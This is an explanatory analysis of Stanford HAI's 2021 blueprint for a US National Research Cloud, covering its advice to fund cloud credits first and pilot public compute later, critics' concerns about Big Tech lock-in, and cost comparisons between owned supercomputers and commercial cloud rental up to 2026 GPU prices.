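# Stanford HAI's Blueprint for a National Research Cloud: Cloud Credits First, Public Computing Later

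## What was the blueprint, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The blueprint, *Building a National AI Research Resource*, is an October 2021 white paper on how the US government could give academic researchers the computing power and government data that modern artificial intelligence requires. Four people at Stanford University wrote it: Daniel Ho, a law professor; Jennifer King, a privacy and data policy fellow; Russell Wald, director of policy at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI); and Christopher Wan, a law and business student. They called the proposed service the National Research Cloud (NRC). Ho, King and colleagues (2021) advised the government to start by paying for academics' time on commercial clouds, run a pilot of publicly owned computing in the meantime, and use the results of both to guide the long-term choice.

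One of the paper's nine chapters covers computing. Three others cover how researchers might access government data, tiered by sensitivity, and how such sharing could comply with the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits what federal agencies may disclose about a person without consent. The rest make the general case for the service and cover its organisation, the ethical review of research, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

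### Compute, clouds and credits

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data, and nearly all of that work is simple arithmetic on an enormous scale. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images on screens, suit this work because they perform many calculations at once. Most AI models are trained on GPUs.

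OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, took roughly 500 quadrillion operations. The model trained for five to six days on two GPUs. Each could perform at most about 1.58 trillion operations a second, and OpenAI assumed that it reached a third of that speed. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that Google-owned DeepMind announced in October 2017, used about 300,000 times as many operations.

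Researchers who do not own enough chips can rent computing from a commercial cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They connect over a network to servers in the company's data centres and pay for the computing they use. Cloud credits are prepaid or subsidised allowances for this rental. The most relevant American example is CloudBank, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme. Researchers applying for certain NSF grants can request cloud funds in the same application, then spend them through a single portal with whichever provider they prefer.

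The alternative is public compute, where the government or a publicly funded institution pays for and controls the machine, though a contractor usually builds it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs supercomputers this way, and the Japanese government worked with Fujitsu to build one called Fugaku. Such a machine costs about the same whether it is busy or idle, whereas the cost of cloud computing depends on use.

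### From open letter to white paper

In October 2019, two years before the paper, HAI's co-directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, proposed a public cloud that would use federal datasets, as Wald recalled in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National AI Research Resource* (2021). They then began sounding out other universities. On 28 March 2020 they published Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), which called for a task force from government, universities and industry to establish the National Research Cloud. Presidents and provosts of 22 leading universities, including Stanford, had signed a joint letter to the President and Congress in support.

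The letter's release date is less clear. Ho and colleagues date its publication to March 2020, but Li and Etchemendy wrote that month that they had decided to hold it back while university leaders dealt with the pandemic. The letter did reach the public. ExecutiveGov quoted its appeal for "substantially more computational, data and human resources", and *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that the universities had submitted it to Congress and the President. In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li put the proposed investment at $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

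Lawmakers from both parties and both chambers turned the request for a task force into a bill. By June 2020 its backers included Amazon Web Services, Google, Mozilla and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). Amazon and Google both sell the kind of computing that a national research cloud might buy.

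Congress passed the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 1 January 2021. Congress asked only for a study and a plan for the cloud, which it renamed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). It defined the NAIRR as a system that gives researchers and students in all disciplines access to compute and to datasets ready for use in AI. On 10 June 2021, the White House announced the members of the task force, which would plan the NAIRR until January 2023.

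By then the Stanford group had been at work for months. Stanford Law School offers policy practicums, courses in which students research a policy problem under faculty direction, and Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021) announced one on the research cloud that February. Ho, King and Wald taught it over two quarters, with Wan as teaching assistant. Thirteen law, business and engineering students compared existing programmes such as Compute Canada, which provides computing to Canadian academics, and the team interviewed privacy lawyers, cloud engineers, government data experts and likely users. In August the team tested its findings at a workshop with people from universities, government, companies and civil society. The intended reader was the task force, and Wald looked forward to telling it, "We just made your job significantly easier". The team later submitted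 the paper to the White House science office and the NSF, which had asked for public comment on the NAIRR.

### The case as it stood in 2021

The blueprint presented the problem as a market failure. Companies do too little basic research because its benefits arrive decades later and go mostly to people other than those who funded it. Universities have traditionally filled the gap with federal money, and the blueprint cited an estimate that 82 percent of the algorithms in use had originated in universities and nonprofit groups with government support. If AI research now required compute and data that only large companies could afford, the field would lose this source of new ideas, and researchers would shift towards profitable topics. The blueprint also argued that the shortage was unfair because it affected some universities more than others. It cited a study in which large technology firms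 and the 50 top-ranked universities published five times as many papers per AI conference as universities ranked between 200 and 500.

The blueprint's evidence on where AI researchers went to work came from HAI's own AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field. In 2011, new AI PhDs were about as likely to go into academia as into industry. Ten years later, two-thirds went into industry and fewer than a quarter into academia. Lack of compute is only one possible reason for this. The blueprint also noted that companies paid far more than universities, and a research cloud would not change salaries. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the index's latest edition, describes a "notable reversal" since then: the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, and the new graduates took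 jobs in academia.

To show the shift in research itself, the blueprint uses the same OpenAI analysis that contains the AlexNet calculation, counting 15 well-known breakthroughs between 2012 and 2018. Companies produced eleven of them and universities four. All eight from 2015 onwards came from companies. The last academic entry was VGG, an image-recognition program that Oxford released in 2014.

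For its list, OpenAI looked for well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time" and gave enough detail for an estimate. A list chosen this way clearly shows who could pay for the largest experiments, but it is poor evidence that universities had run out of important ideas. OpenAI appended a second list of notable results that had needed little compute. One of them is the 2017 paper by Google researchers that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI estimated that its training used slightly less compute than Oxford had used for VGG three years earlier, so a shortage of chips was probably not what kept a university from developing the transformer first. Ho and colleagues claimed only that academic contributions were increasingly confined to problems that need less compute, which is a narrower claim than their numbers might suggest.

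The blueprint puts the cost of training AlphaGo Zero at more than $25 million and compares this with the $90 million annual budget of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. But the Nature article it cites, *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, gives $25 million as an estimate of the hardware's value by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. A laboratory can use the same hardware for many projects, so a single training run accounts for only part of the price. In 2018, OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, and that the cost was much lower when spread over the hardware's working life.

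Better figures than the $25 million were available. In their 2020 call, Li and Etchemendy had used the example of Google's chatbot Meena, which cost nearly $1.5 million in compute to train, and Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* repeated it. Li also cited an estimate of $5 million to $10 million for the compute for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Even these sums far exceed an ordinary research grant, so the argument holds without the $25 million. The paper also compares a $973 million federal budget for non-defence AI research with the $80 billion that five technology companies spent on research and development. This comparison exaggerates the gap in AI spending because the $80 billion covers research of every kind.

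That gap is plain today. Industry produced over 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations University (UNU). This figure counts models and measures compute only indirectly, but training a leading model is the clearest example of what academics lack the compute to do.

Ho and colleagues listed four reasons to doubt that the government should pay for a cloud. Some economists expect AI to change the economy less than its enthusiasts do. A national cloud might strengthen the technology companies whose dominance prompted the proposal, because it would be hard to launch without buying from them. Training AI models also consumes a lot of energy. By one estimate, GPT-3 caused emissions equivalent to 552 tons of carbon dioxide, about 35 times what an average American emits in a year. Finally, some critics consider AI too dangerous to deserve further investment.

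The Blueprint accepted the legislation's premise, that the United States should keep its lead in AI and that this requires wider access to compute and data, rather than rebutting these objections one by one. It explained that the doubts had influenced the design. Uncertainty about AI's potential was a reason to invest in stages, and worry about large companies was part of the reason to take public ownership seriously. The Blueprint also acknowledged that the NRC would not stop power from concentrating in the technology industry, or replace antitrust policy or rules on the ethical use of AI. Opposition also came from free-market critics who wanted to leave the supply of cloud credits to technology companies alone. Members of the Stanford team argued against them in The Hill.

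### Interests and independence

HAI proposed the research cloud and also commissioned the paper on how to build one, so the blueprint was not a neutral inquiry into whether the cloud was a good idea. The blueprint disclosed this and other ties. Stanford had lobbied for the Task Force Act, and Wald had built the coalition behind it and lobbied Congress himself. Li, who gave a guest lecture in the practicum, sat on the task force that the paper was meant to advise. HAI received money and cloud computing support from Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Ho's own laboratory had used cloud credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and King had received research gifts from Mozilla, Facebook and Accenture in an earlier job.

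Ho and colleagues, however, wrote that the research team had worked independently and that "no HAI donors, corporations, or other stakeholders had any involvement" in the research or production of the paper, although they had asked a wide range of people for feedback. Those who gave feedback included staff of IBM and Microsoft, and Vince Kellen of CloudBank, the programme that the Blueprint proposed to expand. HAI's policy forbids donors to dictate research topics or control what its researchers publish.

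The donors Amazon, Google and Microsoft would benefit from the first half of the advice because they sell the cloud services that the government would buy. The second half, a public pilot, could work against their interests by testing a competitor that the blueprint projected would be much cheaper under heavy use. Stanford has an interest in both halves, since its faculty would be eligible for the compute whoever owned the machines.

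## Why did it advise cloud credits first and public compute later?

The government could begin paying for cloud time almost as soon as it had settled the rules, but Ho and colleagues expected that over many years of heavy use this would cost several times as much as owning machines. A public machine would not be ready for years, and nobody knew whether AI researchers would like using it. The Blueprint therefore recommended a dual investment strategy, in which the NRC would expand subsidised cloud access on the model of CloudBank and fund a pilot of public compute to test whether the government could provide a similar service. "The success of the initial investments" would then guide the choice between public and private ownership.

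The blueprint's executive summary calls the public investment a pilot, and its chapter on computing leaves the ownership question open. Some of its authors' wording, however, makes it easy to misread the plan as a call to build a full public system straight away. A passage on where to house the NRC refers to the time "when" it moves from commercial credits to its own cluster of computers. In November 2021, in The Hill's *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, Ho, King and Wald wrote that the government should fund credits "while it builds public cloud computing options for long-term use".

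That placement may have mattered because the White House science office (OSTP) and the NSF considered only the first ten pages of each of the 84 comments they published in their *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021). Stanford used its ten pages for the executive summary and enclosed a draft of the full paper as a supplement.

The computing chapter doesn't specify the pilot's size, budget or end date, or what result would count as success. A task force that followed the advice would have had to decide for itself what the pilot needed to demonstrate.

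### The make-or-buy decision

Buying cloud credits was attractive mainly because the data centres already existed. Many academics already used commercial clouds and knew the software. Providers offered many combinations of chips, memory and storage at different prices, including AI chips developed only for their own clouds. They also handled maintenance and upgrades. Spending would follow demand, so the NRC could grow or shrink without leaving machines idle.

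CloudBank showed how the government could organise cloud purchases for researchers. The University of California's San Diego and Berkeley campuses and the University of Washington run it for the NSF. It combines the University of California's discounts with bulk purchases through a broker, and the NSF's terms forbid overhead charges on the cloud funds. The NRC would have extended a similar service to most of the country's faculty, not only to applicants for certain NSF grants.

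Apart from long-run cost, the main practical problem with credits was that they did not increase the supply of chips. GPUs were scarce in 2021, and Ho and colleagues warned that a programme on the scale of the NRC would require significant new infrastructure even if the government only bought computing time. Performance could also be a problem. Before building four new systems, Compute Canada looked into commercial clouds and concluded that they would cost more and respond too slowly for large research projects that move a lot of data.

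The case for the government building its own system was that it would cost less per unit of work than commercial cloud computing, provided that researchers kept it busy, and would give the government more control. The government could design the system for AI research and would not have to worry that a provider might suddenly withdraw a product or programming interface that a project depended on. It also had experience buying supercomputers. The energy and defence departments contract with a handful of companies for new ones every few years, so officials could estimate the price and already knew the likely bidders.

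Building a public computing system would take about two years, plus the time needed to invite and judge bids. Large projects can take much longer. Japan began the Fugaku programme in 2014, and the machine became the world's fastest in 2020. A public owner must also find a building, pay for electricity and plan for disasters. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's computing facility requested $225 million in 2021 to operate all its systems.

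The owner eventually has to replace the machine. Energy department supercomputers have usually lasted about seven years. Oak Ridge's Titan and Argonne National Laboratory's Mira both ran for that long, and Ho and colleagues estimate that they would still have ranked about 19th and 29th in the world had they stayed in service. The owner may therefore have to pay for a successor while the old machine is still powerful.

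The blueprint's main concern about public compute was usability. Researchers who avoid cloud computing often do so because the systems are hard to use, and public facilities had less experience than companies in helping so many people get started. A pilot could test this at modest cost. Demand was also uncertain. Owning a machine saves money only if demand is nearly continuous, and nobody had measured how much computing American academics would use if they could get it. The blueprint recommended a study of their needs, but several years of spending on credits would provide better evidence than a survey.

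Even a successful pilot would not have ended purchases of commercial cloud computing. The blueprint expected the NRC to need extra capacity when demand peaked, and a commercial cloud is an obvious place to get it. The long-term choice was therefore mainly about who should own the machines used for everyday work.

### What one researcher would receive

Under the blueprint, eligibility would depend on whether a university recognised a researcher as a principal investigator (PI), meaning someone, usually a faculty member, whom it certifies to lead funded projects. Federal grant programmes commonly use the same test. PIs in any field could qualify, including an ecologist at a small university who wants to train a model to find damaged forest in satellite images. Ho and colleagues rejected a scheme for AI specialists alone because such people are few and tend to work at universities that already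 have plenty of compute.

The ecologist's students could use the NRC by working on the project. The Blueprint did not propose separate accounts for all nearly 20 million college students in the United States, although it suggested setting aside some resources for teaching. It also left out businesses. The country had more than 31 million small firms, and the NRC would have had to decide which of their software developers counted as researchers. Federal agencies could qualify by contributing valuable, previously unreleased data.

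The principal investigator (PI) rule is simple because universities check who qualifies, but it excludes some researchers. In 2013, just under 60,000 of some 200,000 academic researchers held jobs other than full-time faculty posts. Many of them may not have qualified as PIs and would have needed one to bring them into a project.

Once eligible, the ecologist would receive a base allowance of compute without writing a proposal. Expert review of every request would have been slow and expensive. The NSF already needed nearly 240,000 reviews a year for its grants. The Blueprint also considered giving each university a block of credits to distribute, but rejected this as the main method because the NRC would have had little say in who used the credits or for what.

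If the forest model outgrew the allowance, the ecologist would apply for more. NRC staff and an outside board of faculty would judge the request on scientific merit, and nobody with a financial interest in an NRC supplier could take part. XSEDE, an NSF-funded network of shared supercomputers, already had a similar two-level system. Small requests needed little more than an abstract and a CV, and usually took less than two weeks. A committee met every quarter to review larger requests, and asked for a detailed plan with measurements of how well the applicant's code ran.

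Compute Canada was the closest working model of a nationwide system. Every principal investigator got basic access, and about 15 percent got more through an annual competition. Volunteer academics assessed the science, while staff checked that each project needed the computing requested. In 2021, 80 volunteers and the staff handled 651 applications in five months, so a national competition doesn't have to require an enormous bureaucracy.

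The 15 percent figure is weaker evidence about how much computing researchers need, because it counts only the PIs who obtained extra capacity, and others may have wanted it. Compute Canada said many groups managed on basic access, but it also estimated that it had met only about 55 percent of the demand for processor time in 2018.

The Canadian allowance also differs from a cloud credit in that it lets researchers run jobs on public machines without priority, so they wait when demand is high. An extra job adds little to the cost of a machine that is already running. In the NRC's first phase, the government would have paid a company for each extra hour of computing. The programme's cost would therefore have depended largely on the size of the base allowance, which Ho and colleagues left to a later study.

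### Why the host would change too

The Blueprint linked the choice of institution to the choice of computing. As long as companies supplied the computing, the harder task would be getting data from federal agencies, so the National Research Cloud (NRC) needed to be close to those agencies. The Blueprint proposed starting with a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a nonprofit body that a government agency sponsors and an outside organisation, such as a university, runs. An FFRDC can access more of its sponsor's data than an ordinary contractor can, and it can recruit skilled staff more easily than an agency can. It would also avoid the Privacy Act's restrictions on matching personal records between agencies, which would have applied to an NRC that was itself an agency.

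Several agencies could sponsor one center together, or each could host its own. Separate centers would make it easier to get each agency's data, but each center would need to arrange its own compute. Commercial credits made this manageable because cloud companies were used to selling to government and universities. A single public machine serving all the centers would need much closer coordination, as would research that combined data from several agencies.

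In the long run, the Blueprint therefore preferred a public-private partnership that would hold both the compute and the data. Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) also had a mixed record on costs and upkeep. NASA's inspector general had found that more than half the equipment at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an FFRDC, was at least 50 years old.

The Blueprint acknowledged that the evidence for partnerships was mixed too. One of its examples was the COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium, whose 43 public and private members gave researchers free computing time during the pandemic. But those members were volunteering in an emergency, and a permanent service would have to pay its suppliers. Another example, Alberta Data Partnerships, has maintained the Canadian province's mapping data and sold access to it since 1997. Its private operator provided the investment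 and takes roughly 80 percent of the profits.

Government officials, academics and technology industry representatives would govern the partnership. The industry would gain a say in running the NRC at about the time the NRC might stop buying most of its computing from cloud companies. The blueprint would bar people with ties to suppliers from judging researchers' applications, but its chapter on organisation sets no similar rule for the people governing the partnership, who might decide whether the NRC keeps buying cloud computing.

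### Would credits entrench the cloud companies?

On 1 October 2021, days before the blueprint came out, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, objected in a joint response to the task force that a national research cloud would strengthen the large technology companies. They were responding to the NAIRR proposal and HAI's earlier advocacy, though one of the four signatories, Brittany Smith of Data & Society, had attended the Stanford team's August workshop.

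The two institutes argued that, in the short to medium term, only the large technology companies could supply enough computing power. These companies own the tools and research environments "that define how AI research gets done". A programme meant to widen access would therefore make academics more dependent on them, and the extra money and influence would make the companies harder to regulate. In FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". She said that even the CIA contracts with Amazon for its AI infrastructure.

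AI Now Institute and Data & Society also quoted HAI's co-director, Etchemendy, who had told *Science* that building something like a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. His remark supports their reading of the original proposal and shows how far the blueprint had moved by recommending a public pilot. Their claim that no large system could be meaningfully separate from the platform companies is less convincing, because Oak Ridge already ran one of the world's fastest supercomputers and the supercomputer maker Cray was building its next. The claim is stronger for software, where the blueprint conceded that public facilities were less proven.

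The two institutes wanted the task force to recommend against building any shared infrastructure. They would have spent the money on scholarships for underrepresented students, on placing scholars who study technology's social effects in federal agencies, and on public forums for communities that AI systems had harmed. They also wanted the NSF to expand its AI research institutes and stop companies from co-funding them.

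Three other critics of the AI industry, Sayash Kapoor, Mihir Kshirsagar and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, supported the NAIRR's aim in a response that OSTP and NSF published. They did not object to cloud subsidies or the industry's concentration. They worried about "AI snake oil", products that cannot work as promised, such as software that claims to judge job candidates from short videos. They also described a reproducibility crisis, in which many scientific papers that used machine learning reported overoptimistic results that other researchers could not reproduce.

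They thought people doing new AI research could turn to commercial clouds, while people checking existing claims had fewer resources. They asked for computing and standard test datasets for such checks, and for better control over datasets that stay in circulation after their creators withdraw them for ethical reasons. The blueprint's base allowance would have met part of this request, because a PI could use it to test someone else's result without persuading a committee that the work was new. The PI would probably have had to enter the merit competition to replicate a large company's model.

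Ho and colleagues had two main replies to the worry about concentration. First, they wrote that public ownership would not avoid the problem, because the government would have to buy its hardware from industries that were also concentrated, and would probably need a major technology company to build the system. Second, they wrote that antitrust deserved its own policy proposals. In The Hill, Ho, King and Wald added that power over AI research was already concentrated, and that failing to create the research cloud would concentrate it further.

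These are reasonable replies to the criticism that the plan would enrich large companies, but they don't address lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a provider. A government that buys a supercomputer from a dominant supplier can keep using it for years, choose much of the software and decide who gets time on it, even if the supplier raises the price of the next one. If the government buys cloud credits instead, access ends when it stops paying, and researchers may have to rewrite code that relies on the provider's tools.

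The blueprint addressed lock-in directly in one place, where it called the cloud market "highly competitive" and said that the NRC could choose new providers whenever a contract ended, every few years. This is hard to reconcile with its later remark that hardware suppliers "also" exist in concentrated industries, which implies that the cloud market is concentrated too. New contracts would protect the government from a bad price, but they would do less for a laboratory that had built its work around one company's software. The familiar software that made buying cloud services attractive also makes it hard to switch providers. CloudBank offers a choice of providers, which reduces dependence on any one company but not on the few large ones as a group.

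Maria Patterson, who had co-written a 2016 paper on shared data platforms for science, suggested a remedy in another response to OSTP and NSF. She wrote that the NAIRR should use only free and open-source software, package each project so that it would run the same way on other machines, and rely on commercial clouds only for overflow capacity. The blueprint's computing chapter attaches no such conditions to credits, although they would have suited its plan well, because researchers with portable work could have moved to public machines if the pilot succeeded.

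AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes a tighter form of lock-in. Microsoft gave OpenAI cloud computing at a fraction of the usual cost, and in return OpenAI committed to spending billions of dollars on cloud services and gave up a share of its future revenue. The blueprint would not have bound academics in this way. But it did suggest that the government might get the best price by choosing a single provider, and the OpenAI deal shows what a provider can ask for in return for a large discount.

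The pilot was the blueprint's best protection against lock-in. A working public system would give researchers an alternative to commercial clouds and the government more leverage in negotiations with cloud companies. But credits could start quickly and would gain users every year, while the pilot would take at least two years to build and had no guaranteed size. If Congress paid for the credits and let the pilot fall behind schedule, the result would be close to what AI Now and Data & Society had predicted.

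## Is public compute really cheaper?

Public compute is usually cheaper than a commercial cloud if researchers keep it busy, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 still supports this. But the blueprint's headline figure, that Amazon would cost 7.5 times as much as a government supercomputer, leaves out most of the cost of running the supercomputer. In a university comparison that counts staff, power and space, the cloud costs about three times as much. At 2026 prices, the ratio ranges from almost one to about four, depending on the chip and the seller.

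### How the blueprint reached 7.5

Ho and colleagues compared Amazon with Summit, an IBM supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory completed in 2018, then the fastest in the world. Summit had 27,648 V100s, an Nvidia GPU widely used in AI research at the time. To match it, they priced 3,456 of Amazon's p3dn.24xlarge instances, rentable servers with eight V100s each. Summit had slightly more memory and twice the network bandwidth, so the comparison slightly favored Amazon.

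The Blueprint takes Summit's cost from the energy department's January 2014 request for bids. The request allowed up to $155 million for building the machine, $15 million for one-off engineering work and about $15 million for five years of maintenance. Interest brought the total to about $192 million, close to the $200 million the press had reported.

For Amazon, they used the company's public price calculator and its cheapest payment plan, then took off 10 percent, a discount that one major research university had negotiated. Amazon's plans lasted one or three years, so they extended the three-year price to five. They reported the results mainly as ratios, but the dollar amounts follow from them:

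- Constant use with the 10 percent discount: 7.5 × $192 million = $1,440 million.
- Constant use at list price: $1,440 million ÷ 0.9 = $1,600 million.
- Discount needed to match Summit: 1 − (192 ÷ 1,600) = 88 percent.
- Fluctuating use with the 10 percent discount: 2.8 × $192 million = about $538 million.

Over five years, 27,648 GPUs in constant use provide about 1.21 billion GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work on one chip). Based on the blueprint's figures, a GPU-hour therefore cost about 16 cents on Summit and $1.19 at Amazon.

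### How busy would the machine be?

In the fluctuating case, every GPU runs for 8.4 hours a day, five days a week. That is 42 of the week's 168 hours, or 25 percent utilisation. Yet Ho and colleagues based this schedule on an assumption that GPUs used for training sit idle 30 percent of the time, which would mean 70 percent utilisation. They may have calculated the 8.4 hours as 70 percent of a 12-hour day. But a supercomputer can run through nights and weekends, because researchers can leave jobs in a queue.

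This mismatch favours Amazon. At 70 percent utilisation, Amazon would have cost about 5.3 times as much as Summit if it had charged the constant-use rate only for the hours used. If the government had needed to reserve every server around the clock to get that rate, the ratio would have stayed at 7.5. The blueprint's figure of 2.8 is therefore low for a busy national facility.

Ho and colleagues thought their two cases should provide "hard upper and lower bounds" on Amazon's cost, but a machine can be idle more than 75 percent of the time. At the hourly price implied by the fluctuating case, about $1.78 per GPU, Amazon would have been cheaper only if Summit had run for less than about 15 hours a week. Idle time alone was therefore unlikely to erase Summit's cost advantage, and running costs were a bigger threat to it.

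### What would it cost to run?

The $192 million covers maintenance but leaves out electricity, the building and most of the staff. Amazon has to cover all of these through its prices. On the blueprint's figures, Summit would have lost its cost advantage under constant use if the missing costs had reached about $250 million a year (the $1,248 million gap spread over five years). Under fluctuating use, about $69 million a year would have been enough. The table below shows how quickly the ratios fall as running costs rise.

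| Running costs added to Summit, per year | Amazon's cost as a multiple of Summit's, constant use | Fluctuating use |
|---|---|---|
| None (the blueprint's estimate) | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| $50 million | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| $69 million | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| $100 million | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| $225 million | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The last row uses the $225 million that Oak Ridge's computing facility requested in 2021. Even if Summit had accounted for the whole request, it would have been slightly cheaper than Amazon under constant use.

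Summit's share must have been smaller, because the request covered all the facility's systems. Some of the money may have gone towards preparing for Frontier, a $500 million successor that Oak Ridge was building that year. Some may also have paid for maintenance that the $192 million already includes. A facility of this kind also employs staff to help researchers use the machines, and a cloud programme would need such staff too.

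The blueprint doesn't show how much of the $225 million request was for running Summit. If it was more than about 31 percent, which seems quite possible for the facility's main machine, Amazon would have been cheaper under fluctuating use. The finding that Summit was cheaper is therefore fairly secure for a machine in constant use but doubtful for one used 42 hours a week.

Ho and colleagues called their comparison rough and acknowledged that it might omit some non-hardware costs, which was one of their reasons for recommending a pilot. They also noted that the government might negotiate a better discount and that hardware costs and cloud prices would change over five years. The price changes matter because their method assumes that Amazon would charge as much for an ageing chip in the fifth year as in the first. A real research cloud would also have bought its systems in stages and upgraded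 them over time.

Other omissions make Amazon look cheaper by comparison. The estimate mostly leaves out data storage, which Compute Canada had found to be 40 times as expensive on commercial clouds as on its own systems. Federal security rules, such as a requirement to keep data in the United States, could also raise the government's price above the commercial rate. The estimate also covers only five years, although the energy department has usually kept its supercomputers for about seven.

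### What did universities find?

Besides Summit, the blueprint cited a study of Purdue University's shared cluster, which found that over five years the same computing would have cost 2.73 times as much at Amazon, 3.24 times at Microsoft and 5.54 times at Google. Indiana University put its total investment in a supercomputer called Big Red II at $10.1 million, against $24.9 million for a three-year reservation at Amazon, about 2.5 times as much. At Virginia Tech, five years of computing cost about $15.5 million on the university's own clusters and would have cost $136.3 million at Amazon, nearly nine times as much. Compute Canada estimated in 2016 that commercial clouds would cost 4 to 10 times as much as owning and operating its clusters.

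The four studies agree that owning machines is cheaper than using commercial clouds, but not on how much cheaper. All four concern institutions that had already chosen to own machines and kept them busy enough to justify a study, so they provide little evidence about universities where ownership went badly. The same limitation applies to a 2020 survey by CASC, an American association of academic computing centres. Most of the centres surveyed were experimenting with commercial clouds, and none had found them cheaper than existing methods.

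Compute Canada attributed the gap to availability. Commercial customers pay for systems that are almost always available, while most researchers can tolerate a queue or an occasional shutdown. By accepting less availability, Compute Canada could buy more computing power with the same money. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) made a similar argument nine years later, calling public clouds "prohibitively expensive" for leading research because providers must meet the security and reliability requirements of online shops and other businesses.

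*Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research* (Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful recent account of full costs. It adds up the costs of buying, maintaining, administering, powering and housing an owned system. It then multiplies the hours of computing by the hourly price of a similar cloud server to get the cloud cost, and divides that by the cost of ownership. A ratio above one means owning is cheaper.

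A 2018 study found that, by this measure, outsourcing would have cost one university three times as much as running its own supercomputer. The federal government would have paid companies two to three times as much for cloud services as it paid universities. Snapp-Childs and colleagues maintain that the study's general conclusion "holds today", but its figures predate the blueprint and the recent surge in demand for AI chips. Snapp-Childs and colleagues have an interest in the answer, because they work at university computing centres and one of them, Craig Stewart, led the 2018 study.

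The comparison depends heavily on which cloud price it uses. Spot prices, the lowest, are for spare capacity that the provider can take back at any moment. To match Summit, Amazon would have needed to cut the long-term plan price used in the blueprint by 88 percent. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025) reports spot savings of close to 90 percent, but providers measure those savings from the full hourly price, which is higher, so spot capacity would probably still have cost more than Summit. Spot capacity also suits short, independent jobs better than a long training run across many servers, where losing one server can stop the whole run. Snapp-Childs and colleagues argue that reserved servers, which cost much more, are the proper equivalent of a university cluster.

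They also describe cases in which renting makes sense, such as when a few researchers need unusual hardware, a project's demand comes in bursts, or a very small college cannot hire and keep the staff that a machine needs. They note that U.S. institutions that invest in cloud services typically do so for reasons other than saving money.

### What do the prices of 2026 imply?

The V100 is now several generations old. Researchers who want current Nvidia hardware choose among chips such as the H100 and the newer B200 and B300, and the cost difference between owning and renting varies widely by chip.

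*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper about how cloud companies bill for AI models' hidden reasoning, estimates that an owned server costs about $1.70 for every hour that each GPU is available, whether or not anyone uses it. The estimate starts with $285,000 for eight GPUs, adds 18 percent for networking and storage, and spreads the total over five years at 9.33 percent interest. It then adds 3.5 percent of the capital cost each year for operations and $150 a month per kilowatt for data centre space.

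Idle hours raise the cost of each busy hour. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a study of the economics of running AI models, makes the usual correction by dividing the hourly cost by the utilisation. The $1.70 then becomes about $1.90 at 90 percent utilisation, $2.40 at 70 percent and $3.40 at 50 percent. Electricity adds roughly 20 cents per busy hour at the price assumed in *Who Pays for Thinking?*. The cost model uses assumed rates, not any owner's accounts, and a public facility might borrow at less than 9.33 percent.

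The server's price and power use are consistent with the H100, whose rental price depends heavily on the seller. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of AI tools for scientific research, lists September 2026 rates of about $2 to $3.50 per GPU-hour at specialist cloud companies and $7 to $11 at Microsoft and Amazon. In mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual deals with specialist companies was $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Sochat and Milroy report that Amazon charges $55.04 to $92.46 an hour for a server with eight H100s on demand and $31.46 if the customer reserves it.

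With these prices, and electricity included, the break-even points are as follows.

| H100 rental | Price per GPU-hour | Utilisation above which owning is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist clouds, actual deals (October 2026) | $2.74 | 67 percent |
| Median advertised rate (October 2026) | $3.53 | 51 percent |
| Amazon, reserved in advance (2025) | $3.93 | 46 percent |
| Amazon, lowest on-demand rate (2025) | $6.88 | 25 percent |

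At 70 percent utilisation, a government that owned H100s would save almost nothing compared with renting from the cheapest sellers. Renting at Amazon's or Microsoft's on-demand rates would cost about 2.7 to 4.2 times as much as owning. But the blueprint used Amazon's cheapest long-term plan, so the reserved rate is a closer comparison. That rate is about 1.5 times the cost of owning at 70 percent utilisation and about twice the cost under constant use, both far below 7.5 times.

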